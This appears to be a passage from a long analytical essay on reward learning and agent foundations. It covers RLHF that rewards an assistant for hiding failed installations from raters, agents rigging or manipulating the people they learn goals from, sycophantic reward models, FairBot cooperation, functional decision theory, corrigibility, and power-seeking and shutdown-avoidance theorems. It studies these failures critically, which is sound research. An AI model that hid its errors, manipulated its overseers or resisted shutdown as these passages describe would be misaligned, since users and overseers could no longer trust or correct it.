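Suppose that an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5 to the user, a failure that the assistant reports is worth 1, and a hidden failure is worth −3, because the user goes on to rely on software that isn't there. Successes and hidden failures both leave a clean log. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the installation worked, so she values the log at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4. She prefers a clean log to one that reports an error about 92 per cent of the time. The reward model therefore learns to score a hidden failure 2.4 points above a reported one, although it is worth 4 points less to the user.

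| Assistant's policy | Average score from the fitted reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Report errors | 2.2 | 3 |
| Hide errors | 3.4 | 1 |

An assistant trained to maximise the fitted reward will hide its errors, even if the rater is not gullible. Her 80 per cent estimate is exactly right if one assistant in four hides its errors, which might well be true when she makes her comparisons. The estimate is out of date once training produces an assistant that always hides them. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly which policy had produced each log and reasoned perfectly, though they call this case unrealistic. In the example, such a rater would value a clean log at 5 from the assistant that reports errors and at 1 from the one that hides them, and the averages in the two columns would agree.

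Their main theorem covers any setting in which each state of the world always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is optimal only for the fitted reward with one that is optimal only for the true reward. Relative to the second policy, the first must show at least one of two faults, deceptive inflation or overjustification. Deceptive inflation means that the policy makes raters overestimate it by more, on average, and gets a higher fitted score. Overjustification means that the policy makes raters underestimate it by less but has a lower true value. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole hour with an adviser on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

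The word "deceptive" needs the same check as "learns". The definition covers the rater's error and the policy's score, but not what the policy represents or aims at. A policy would meet it even if it found the redirection trick by chance during training and had no representation of raters. The theorem supports the claim that RLHF can reward misleading behaviour. The paper's title suggests more than that, though the definition is explicit enough for a reader to see the difference.

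Lang and colleagues show that telling the learning algorithm what raters can see and believe sometimes repairs the fit, but it is not enough in the installation example. The comparisons reveal only the value of a clean log, 3.4, which is an average weighted 80 per cent to success and 20 per cent to hidden failure. Values of 5 for success and −3 for hidden failure give that average, but so do 3 and 5, which would make hiding a failure better than succeeding. More comparisons would not distinguish between the two pairs. In general, Lang and colleagues show, the feedback cannot rule out any change to the rewards that averages out to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever she observes.

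They tested the repair on four small cases in which the ordinary method failed. It found the best policy in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous there too. They also proved that when the feedback is unambiguous, a small error in the model of the rater's beliefs does little damage. But somebody has to supply that model, and people do not form beliefs about the entire state of a complicated computer system.

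### What behaviour leaves open

Even a rater who sees everything makes mistakes, so fitting a reward model to her choices requires an assumption about which ones are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The reward function an observer infers therefore depends on assumptions about her biases.

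A man who eats cake every evening may want cake and be good at getting what he wants. He may hate cake and be perfectly bad at getting what he wants. Or he may want nothing and eat cake by reflex. All three accounts predict the same behavior, so watching him for longer won't help. Asking him won't settle it, because his answer is another action that needs the same kind of explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and the problem remains.

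Preferring the simplest account, as scientists usually do with this kind of underdetermination, makes matters worse here. Any pair of planner and reward must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The reflex account comes close to that minimum, because it consists of the behaviour plus a reward that is always zero. A realistic account of a person's wants and weaknesses has to contain more information. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the realistic account also adds almost nothing to its length, so preferring simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Part of this argument is semi-formal, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language for measuring length. If an agent has no idea which reward is correct, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function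 will be at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer must add normative assumptions, their term for claims about people's wants or reasoning that the designer cannot learn from observation. This leaves open the possibility that one person can learn what another wants. People often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, which suggests that they already share such assumptions.

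The Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption of this sort. It rules out the man who hates cake by assuming that people pick the better option more often than the worse one. This is sensible, but it also implicitly treats every consistent tendency as a preference, even in harder cases. If raters tend to pick longer answers, they may value the extra detail, or they may mistake length for thoroughness. Anyone who thinks the raters' liking for length is a bias has to base that judgement on something other than the formula, and correct the data or the model accordingly.

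### Questions that settle their own answers

So far the agent has had no influence on what the learning process concludes, but an agent that learns its objective while pursuing it may have some. Suppose a person wants one of two tasks done, with even odds on which. The agent earns 10 points for doing the first task if she wants it, 4 for doing the second if she wants that one, and nothing for doing the unwanted task. The agent can ask her a fair question, or a leading question to which she always replies that she wants the first task.

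| Question | Expected points if the agent takes her reply at face value | Expected points if it allows for the question's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 7 | 7 |
| Leading | 10 | 5 |

If the agent is specified to treat whatever she replies as what she wants, it does better to ask the leading question, because that guarantees the task with the higher payoff. If the agent instead updates by Bayes's rule, and its model assumes that everyone agrees to leading questions, it learns nothing from the reply to one. The odds stay even and the first task is worth only 5 on average, so the agent asks a fair question. One could describe either agent as learning what she wants by asking her.

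*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition, unriggability, that excludes the first agent. A learning process is unriggable if, at every point, the agent's policy does not affect its expected final estimate of the reward function. A fair question leaves the expected probability of the first task at one half. The leading question moves it to 1, so the process is riggable.

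Riggable processes can produce behaviour that isn't learning in the ordinary sense. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid to act as a child choosing between two careers. Reaching a pile of money earns 10 if the right career is banker, and reaching a stethoscope earns 1 if it is doctor. The learning rule fixes the right career when the child first asks a parent. In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it never asks. Until it asks, the rule treats the two careers as equally likely, so the agent values going straight for the money at 4.9. That choice would be worth −0.1 if judged by the career either parent would have named. In another version, the agent already knows that its mother will say "banker", but it still walks over to ask her before collecting the money, because the rule doesn't count her answer until she gives it.

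An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program whose goal depends on a coin toss. On heads it plays white and should win as white, and on tails it plays black and should win as black. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance of each goal remains one half, so the process is unriggable, but the program does best by swapping because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. They therefore define a stronger property, calling a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment and the agent's observations only give it information about those facts.

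Several designs pass this stronger test:

- The agent treats a person's preferences as fixed before its first action, and models her replies as evidence about them.
- Its goal is whatever somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago.
- Its goal is whatever somebody would have written in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still forge a message, but the forgery carries no information about the message that would have been there.

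A reward model that developers fit in advance and then freeze also passes, because the second network can't change its scores. Freezing protects the scores from tampering but doesn't help raters who saw only the log. Armstrong and colleagues argue that designs that let people correct the goal while the agent runs, as corrigibility usually requires, will almost certainly be riggable. They add that a designer who wants to avoid this must decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

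An agent can also satisfy the formal property while doing what the property was supposed to prevent. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considers a robot in an assistance game that could begin by drugging or deceiving the person, which would change what she pursues afterwards. The robot might attribute her later behaviour to the manipulation, but it would then need a way to tell manipulation from ordinary influence, and her behaviour alone does not provide one. Or it might assume that she always had a single complicated preference, for one outcome if she is not drugged and another if she is. Under that assumption the robot never changes what she wants, so the learning process is formally uninfluenceable. In practice, the robot decides whether to drug her according to which outcome is easier to achieve.

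### Treating a reward as a clue

In another proposal, *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that a designer's hand-written reward function is partly wrong. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In their example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt, and does not think of lava. A robot that takes her reward literally drives straight through any lava in its path.

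The inference assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training),

where β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes's rule turns this into probabilities for the intended reward. Since the training maps contain no lava, a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there, and what Alice wrote cannot favour either.

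A caption in the paper says the result makes the robot "realize that it cannot trust" the weight on lava. Formally, this realisation is a probability distribution over possible weights that the evidence did not narrow. Whether the robot avoids lava depends on how it uses that distribution to choose a route. Suppose that crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, and that driving round it loses 2 points.

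| How the robot plans | Through the lava | Round the lava | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the written reward literally | 0 | −2 | Through |
| Averages over the inferred rewards | 0 | −2 | Through |
| Assumes the worst inferred reward | −10 | −2 | Round |

The second robot has done all the inference and still drives into the lava. Averaging over possible rewards gives the same plan as using their mean, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in their appendix. The robot would avoid lava only if the starting probabilities already favoured avoiding it. They therefore add a separate planner that maximises the reward in the worst case, and the caution comes from this planner. The inference is also necessary, because a worst-case planner that considered only the written reward would have no other possible rewards to guard against.

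To judge which outcome is worst, the planner needs a reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. If the robot compares every plan with staying where it is, it tends to stay there whenever it is very unsure. Comparing plans with the average features of the training runs worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expected the right choice to vary with the situation. The planner also avoids anything unfamiliar, whether good or bad. It would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids the lava, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the robot understood what Alice meant.

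On the test maps, the combined system avoided lava far more reliably than a robot that took the reward literally, including in a harder version where the designer had built no lava detector. The abstract correctly describes the combination as inference whose results the robot uses "to plan risk-averse behavior". A short summary can more easily omit the planner. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), for example, introduces the method as inferring a distribution over rewards, which "allows the agent to avoid problems" from an incorrect reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) instead lists the inference and the cautious policy as two steps, which takes one more sentence but makes clear that the caution comes from the policy.

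### How closely current reward models track intent

These results don't measure how far an actual reward model departs from what its developers intended. Malik and colleagues built one of the main tests of reward models. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, a model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They evaluated more than 100 models, and the best averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 at spotting answers that miss the point of the question and 96.7 on safety, but only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

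Surface features may account for part of the high scores. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for such shortcuts in the same benchmark. In the subset on missing the point, length and formatting were strong predictors of which answers were good, and in the safety subset an apologetic refusal perfectly predicted the label wherever it appeared. In the subset on precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features survived the search. This is also the subset where the best model scores lowest, which fits the shortcut explanation. But precise instructions may simply be harder, and the search examined the benchmark's answers without checking whether any reward model uses these cues.

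*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports more controlled tests on five reward models, including the one then at the top of that benchmark. To measure flattery, the researchers kept only the questions on which a model already ranked the right answer first, then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong one. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time, and the leading model did so 31 per cent of the time. Ignorance can't explain these errors, because the same model had ranked the right answer first before the user gave an opinion, so its scores must depend on something other than correctness.

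Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, and the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. The oldest model rewarded padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The researchers reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the network's internal activity, with little loss of benchmark accuracy. The same method failed on flattery because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. These results come from questions with checkable answers, and the biases are harder to measure cleanly on open-ended requests.

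The available evidence suggests similar patterns in open-ended answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges. These models preferred the structured version of an answer 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent of the time. For vague answers and jargon, they favoured these superficial qualities over what people value more than 50 per cent of the time.

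A benchmark may also not cover everything people want. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and similar systems on safety, morality and stereotyping. Among the 24 with published scores on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with higher accuracy on questions that have a labelled answer (a rank correlation of 0.80) and with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56). The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37. With only 24 models, that is too weak to show that higher-scoring models are worse at avoiding gender stereotypes, but it gives no support to the assumption that they are better.

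A reward model's failure on a test can also be misleading. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results, one highly ranked model chose the morally acceptable action in only 39 per cent of one set of everyday cases. When they reworded the prompt to state what to look for, the figure rose to 99.6 per cent. They attribute the low score to the test's format, not to the model's ethical judgement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists newer benchmarks that cover a wider range, including one that checks whether a reward model follows an individual user's criteria when the answers are about equally good.

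### When the shorthand is harmless

Researchers who say that a reward model "learns preferences" can reply that their colleagues know what they mean. Malik and colleagues write that developers often design these models to "model human preferences". Their background section then gives the formula, the loss and the form of the data, and mentions that the rankings may come from automatic checks or other language models as well as from people. They also report accuracy by subject and warn that the highest-scoring reward model will not necessarily produce the best language model, partly because the two models work better together when they are trained from the same base model. A reader who at first reads too much into "preferences" can correct the mistake from these details. Replacing the phrase throughout with "predicts which answer the labelling process marked as chosen" would make the paper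 duller without making it more accurate.

The defence works for a paper like that, and for the fully observed case in Lang and colleagues' work, where the everyday phrase nearly matches the theorem. It fails when somebody uses the phrase as a premise. If "the model has learned what users want", it seems to follow that an assistant with a high score will tell users about a failed installation, since users want to know. That conclusion doesn't follow from the more precise description, "the model predicts which log a rater will choose after reading only the log", which also makes the missing information easy to spot.

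## Agents said to recognise facts about themselves

Agent foundations also contains claims that an agent recognises another program like itself, realises that its copies will choose as it does, or understands that its own design may contain mistakes. These claims are harder to specify than claims about reward models, which concern what other people want, because the reasoning an agent uses to recognise such facts is part of what it has to recognise. In at least one case, however, mathematicians have worked through this self-reference in full, and the behaviour follows from the specification.

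### Two programs that prove each other cooperative

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Game theorists generally believe that rational players who meet only once will defect. The outcome can change if the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before choosing.

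The simplest cooperative program compares its opponent's code with its own. IsMeBot, an example in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies of IsMeBot cooperate, but they stop if somebody adds a comment to one of them, even though the comment doesn't change how it runs. This is because IsMeBot checks only whether the text matches, not whether its opponent would cooperate. Each program could instead run the other to find out what it does, but then each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish.

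Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted a program "that can deduce for itself whether another agent is worth cooperating with". Their FairBot cooperates if there is a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must start from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. These axioms can express facts about programs because every program can be written as a number.

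It is hard to guess what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation looks consistent, but so does mutual defection. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 decides between them. Suppose a formal system can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. In symbols, with □P standing for "P has a proof":

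if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

A system can prove the first sentence only when it can also prove P. This is surprising, since one might expect it to prove that sentence for every P, on the grounds that proofs establish only truths.

For two FairBots, 1 and 2, let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 1's code makes it cooperate if B has a proof, and FairBot 2's code makes it cooperate if A has one.
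2. Suppose that "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof and so does B.
3. By step 1, both programs then cooperate, so A and B are both true.
4. This reasoning uses only the two programs' code and elementary logic, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce it. It therefore proves "if 'A and B' has a proof, then A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

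The supposition in step 2 is only hypothetical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that, for a FairBot playing against itself, it is enough that a proof, if one existed, would satisfy the program's condition for cooperating. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The argument doesn't require the two programs to look alike, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

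The result depends on exactly what the program tries to prove. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both defect. Their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, so a reader who relied on that impression would wrongly expect them to cooperate.

FairBot passes McDermott's renaming test. Even if it were called G0034, a reader could work out from its code that it cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it. "Recognises a cooperator" is a fair summary if "cooperator" means a program whose cooperation has a proof of the required kind. As long as Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it can miss chances to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues describe variants that reason from stronger axioms, and FairBot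 fails to reach mutual cooperation with the most demanding of them.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, although it would earn more by defecting. Its name could make this look like decency, but Barasz and colleagues reply that it is "too tempting to anthropomorphize agents in this context". They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put this person in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it doesn't. Formally, this is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, from slightly stronger axioms, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the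 unconditional cooperator.

The FairBot of the theorem is also not quite a runnable program, because its search through all possible proofs never ends if there is no proof to find. Barasz and colleagues work with logical formulas instead of programs, which they call a "bait-and-switch" and justify by pointing to versions that check only proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is high enough, two such programs still cooperate, though the search may take impractically long. The programs must also receive each other's exact source code. Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

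### Choosing for a twin

FairBot draws its conclusion from the other program's code. In functional decision theory, the agent is supposed to learn what its copies will do by considering its own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, introduce the theory with a woman who plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason in the same way. The woman's payoffs are:

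| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, one of the two standard accounts of rational choice, she should consider only the effects of her action, which has none in the other room. If the twin cooperates with probability q, she can expect $1,000,000q from cooperating and $1,000,000q + $1,000 from defecting. Defecting is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so both women defect and leave with $1,000 each.

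Under functional decision theory, she treats her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function that her twin is also computing. She asks "how this very course of reasoning should conclude". If it concludes in favour of cooperating, both women cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, whereas she gets $1,000 if it concludes in favour of defecting. She realises that her choice settles her twin's, so she cooperates.

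This argument relies on r, the probability that the twin's choice would match hers, whichever choice the function produced. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000r and defecting is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, so cooperating is better when r is above 0.5005. It seems natural to set r to 1 for an exact twin, but for someone who only thinks in a similar way, whether cooperating is better depends on how r is determined. She cannot measure r by observing what happens when the function gives the other answer, because it gives only one answer for any given input. If that answer is "cooperate", asking what her twin would do if it were "defect" is like asking what else would change if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336.

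Yudkowsky and Soares are open about this. Their first formula needs an operator that adjusts the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which a false mathematical sentence is true, and they write that "it's not clear how to define" one. Their second formula avoids the operator by requiring an extra input, G:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a with the highest expected value under do(FDT(P, G, x) = a).

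Here P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what she has observed, and G for a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, sets one quantity to a chosen value, recalculates everything that the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest unchanged. The best action is to cooperate if G has an arrow from the woman's function to her twin's choice, and to defect if it doesn't.

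The woman therefore "realises" something that whoever set up the problem has already drawn as an arrow in G. The arrow plays the same part as the camera in the vase example, but engineers know how to build a camera. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is not yet clear how to construct such a diagram, or whether Pearl's framework allows a satisfactory one. They say that working out these dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

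They regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also notice when someone is predicting their behaviour, and take it into account. These examples give reason to hope for a definition but don't provide one. A reader who finds the twin argument obvious is supplying the missing step herself, as with the contemplative computer that Yudkowsky mocked in 2008.

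### Critics and defenders

Schwarz published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, and it still relies on a link between an agent's choice and other implementations of her decision function.) One of Schwarz's objections is that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to suppose that the theory recommends a different choice from the one it does. Mathematicians usually suppose something false to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. By that standard, if the theory had recommended a different choice in one of its standard problems, a certain box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain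 a round square. He also asks whether changing the function's output for one problem would change its outputs for others. If it did, the theory might recommend an action because of the benefits of a different action in a different situation.

Schwarz also describes another way to get twins to cooperate. In his version, twin prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Under causal decision theory, a prisoner who cares only about her own sentence should confess. But suppose she minds her twin's years in prison as much as her own. If the twin stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If the twin confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is never worse, so she stays silent. This specification is complete, and it doesn't depend on what would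 have happened if a function had given a different output. But it works by changing what the prisoner wants, so it doesn't show that a selfish prisoner would cooperate because she had realised something.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, concluded that without an account of these suppositions, functional decision theory was "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". He illustrated one of the difficulties with an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. The two compute different functions if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same function if it means the opposite abroad. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines themselves determines which is right. Likewise, whether a simulation of an agent runs the agent's own function, and so whether to draw an arrow in G, would depend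 on how somebody chose to read the symbols.

One reader replied that the calculators are equivalent up to translation, and that this is all the theory needs, because an agent can pair her own choice with the simulation's equivalent output. MacAskill had raised a difficulty for answers of this kind. Most accounts of computation allow a physical process to run many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy happened to match the agent's function under some translation, supposing that the function had a different output would mean supposing a different economy too.

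MacAskill also objected to what the theory recommends. Suppose you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because an agent whose function outputs "left" would almost certainly have found no bomb there and saved $100.

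Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended this recommendation in the comments on MacAskill's post. He thought a strategy should be judged by its odds before anyone looks in the boxes, just as a good bet is still good if the gambler loses. He also said that the theory's vagueness was "partly by design", because the name was an umbrella term for several theories. He thought a related theory, updateless decision theory, made the point more clearly. Before the agent observes anything, it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities that define the problem. This definition is complete for games with one player, but Demski acknowledged that it doesn't address games with several players or uncertainty about mathematical facts. To apply it to the twins, someone would first have to declare that they count as one player,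 which is what the woman was supposed to realise.

Demski agreed that defining the suppositions was a "grave difficulty", but argued that other decision theories face it too. Causal decision theory, for example, also takes its diagram as given. He also argued that physics is mathematics, so imagining a different physical event means imagining a mathematical falsehood. He gave up that argument after a reader pointed out that such a change can be defined by altering the state of a physical system partway through. His comparison of the diagrams is only partly right, because Yudkowsky and Soares credit Pearl with a compelling account of how to find causal arrows through observation and experiment, and say that nobody has one for the other arrows.

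### Agents outside and inside their world

These questions don't arise for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal ideal of a learning agent, because AIXI is not part of its own world. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so one ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

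Each of these programs takes AIXI's actions as outside input. AIXI itself cannot be one of the programs, because they are all computable and no computer could carry out AIXI's calculation. AIXI can consider a world in which rewards stop after a certain action, but not one in which the process choosing its actions is an object that somebody could damage, copy or reprogram. The formula contains nothing that would correspond to the claim that AIXI "knows it is running on the computer in the corner".

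In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents like this dualistic. They compare Alexei, who is outside the video game he plays, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, is made of the same materials, and can reason about and alter herself. Demski and Garrabrant think AIXI explains well how Alexei works, but that nobody has a comparable theory for Emmy.

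Giving an agent complete knowledge of its own code is not enough. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs about what it would get in each case. If it finds a proof that taking the five leads to more money, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

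Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the five, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in formal logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof. If the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof and takes the five.

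The theorem that lets FairBots cooperate thus makes this agent give up five dollars. The agent needs to know what would happen if it took the ten, but the sentence it proves is true only because it doesn't take the ten. The code therefore doesn't fit the description a programmer could reasonably give it, that it works out what each action would lead to and takes the better one. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own action does not reliably help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left because it expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, damage that would have other bad consequences. It never learns that the right-hand path might be fine.

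Demski and Garrabrant describe their work in the abstract as "an informal survey of obstacles" and do not claim to have solved any of them. They say that they treat the research as an intellectual puzzle, not as an instrumental strategy. They worry that developers of powerful systems may still be using the wrong basic concepts, but they do not predict that real systems will fail because they are "bad at counterfactuals". Citing the five-dollar agent as a forecast about future AI therefore adds a claim that they explicitly declined to make.

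### An agent that treats itself as possibly flawed

Demski and Garrabrant include corrigibility among their open problems. Yudkowsky calls the part that concerns self-knowledge the "hard problem of corrigibility". The problem is to build an agent that sees itself as its makers see it, as something that may contain mistakes it cannot detect and that people may need to correct. Utility indifference, by contrast, removes a reason to resist shutdown without giving the agent any view of its own design. The hard problem has no accepted formal statement.

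An obvious first attempt, similar to the off-switch game, is to have the agent estimate the probability that a fault in its design has made it choose a harmful action, and wait for a person's decision when that probability is high enough. The agent would calculate this probability using the same design that may be faulty, so a bug like the sign error in Carey's example could make the estimate 0.

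Standard probability theory makes the problem harder. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a Bayesian agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Such an agent can be unsure about the weather or what people want, but it can't suspect that it has made an arithmetic mistake.

Löb's theorem limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are reliable. A system that proved "if P has a proof, then P is true" for every P would also prove every P, including the false ones. But this limit doesn't by itself make an agent ask for help. A designer would still have to specify whom the agent consults, what counts as a correction (which may mean identifying a button press in the agent's model of the world) and why the agent should accept a correction that it calculates to be wrong.

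Yudkowsky posed all this as a problem, so one could argue that his description sets a target for research and promises nothing about any agent. That is a good answer to the charge of overclaiming, but it leaves open whether the target is useful. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by a researcher in agent foundations, argues for concentrating on specific confusions that matter for safety, such as "What does it mean for one system to reliably allow correction by another?" Its author suspects that researchers often use curiosity as an excuse for working on other questions. A commenter replied that scientists find new paradigms by following the clearest anomalies, as Einstein did. The author thought that making AI safe was more like landing on the moon, because the goal is fixed.

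Researchers also need a way to tell whether they have reached a target. For the five-and-ten problem, they can check whether a proposed agent takes the ten. They have no comparable test for the hard problem. Nayebi's agent, for example, waits for permission because its objective rewards waiting, and nothing in the agent represents a fault in its own design. Two people could agree about everything the agent does but disagree about whether that solves the problem, and they would have no formal criterion to settle the matter.

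The defence also depends on how researchers present their work. Soares and colleagues, like Demski and Garrabrant, say openly what they could not formalise. Yudkowsky and Soares do the same in the technical part of their paper, but in the introduction they credit functional decision theory with "practical feasibility" and state that its agents "attain high utility in a host of decision problems". Someone who read only the introduction would not learn that each of those results depends on a diagram that nobody yet knows how to construct in general.

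## Theorems about ideal agents read as forecasts about trained ones

Most of the descriptions covered so far made an agent sound safer or wiser than its specification. The opposite happens when people read a theorem about ideal agents as a warning about trained ones.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Sceptics replied that such fears come from imagining machines as people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute by proving which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Alex Turner, the lead author, came to think that the paper contained one of the confusions he criticised in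 *Dreams of AI alignment*.

### Two doors

Turner and colleagues define a state's POWER, which they write in capitals, as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ].

R is a reward function drawn from some probability distribution, and V*(s) is the highest total reward under R that an agent can expect from state s onwards. As in Nayebi's theorem, γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because an agent has no control over its current state, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore roughly the reward per step that an agent could obtain from s, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

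Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to shutdown, which the agent can never leave. The right door leads to a room from which it can enter any one of three states, each also permanent. Each state has a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently with all values equally likely. The POWER of shutdown is 0.5, the average of one draw. The POWER of the room is 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. By the paper's definition, going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left.

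Suppose that only the end state's reward counts, as it does for an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless run. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so going right is optimal for three quarters of the draws.

The theorems don't depend on this particular distribution. Any reward function's rewards can be rearranged among the states. If the four end states have four different rewards, there are 24 arrangements. Six of them give shutdown the highest reward, and 18 give it to A, B or C. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour one action over another, they mean that for every reward function, at least as many arrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

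### What the count leaves out

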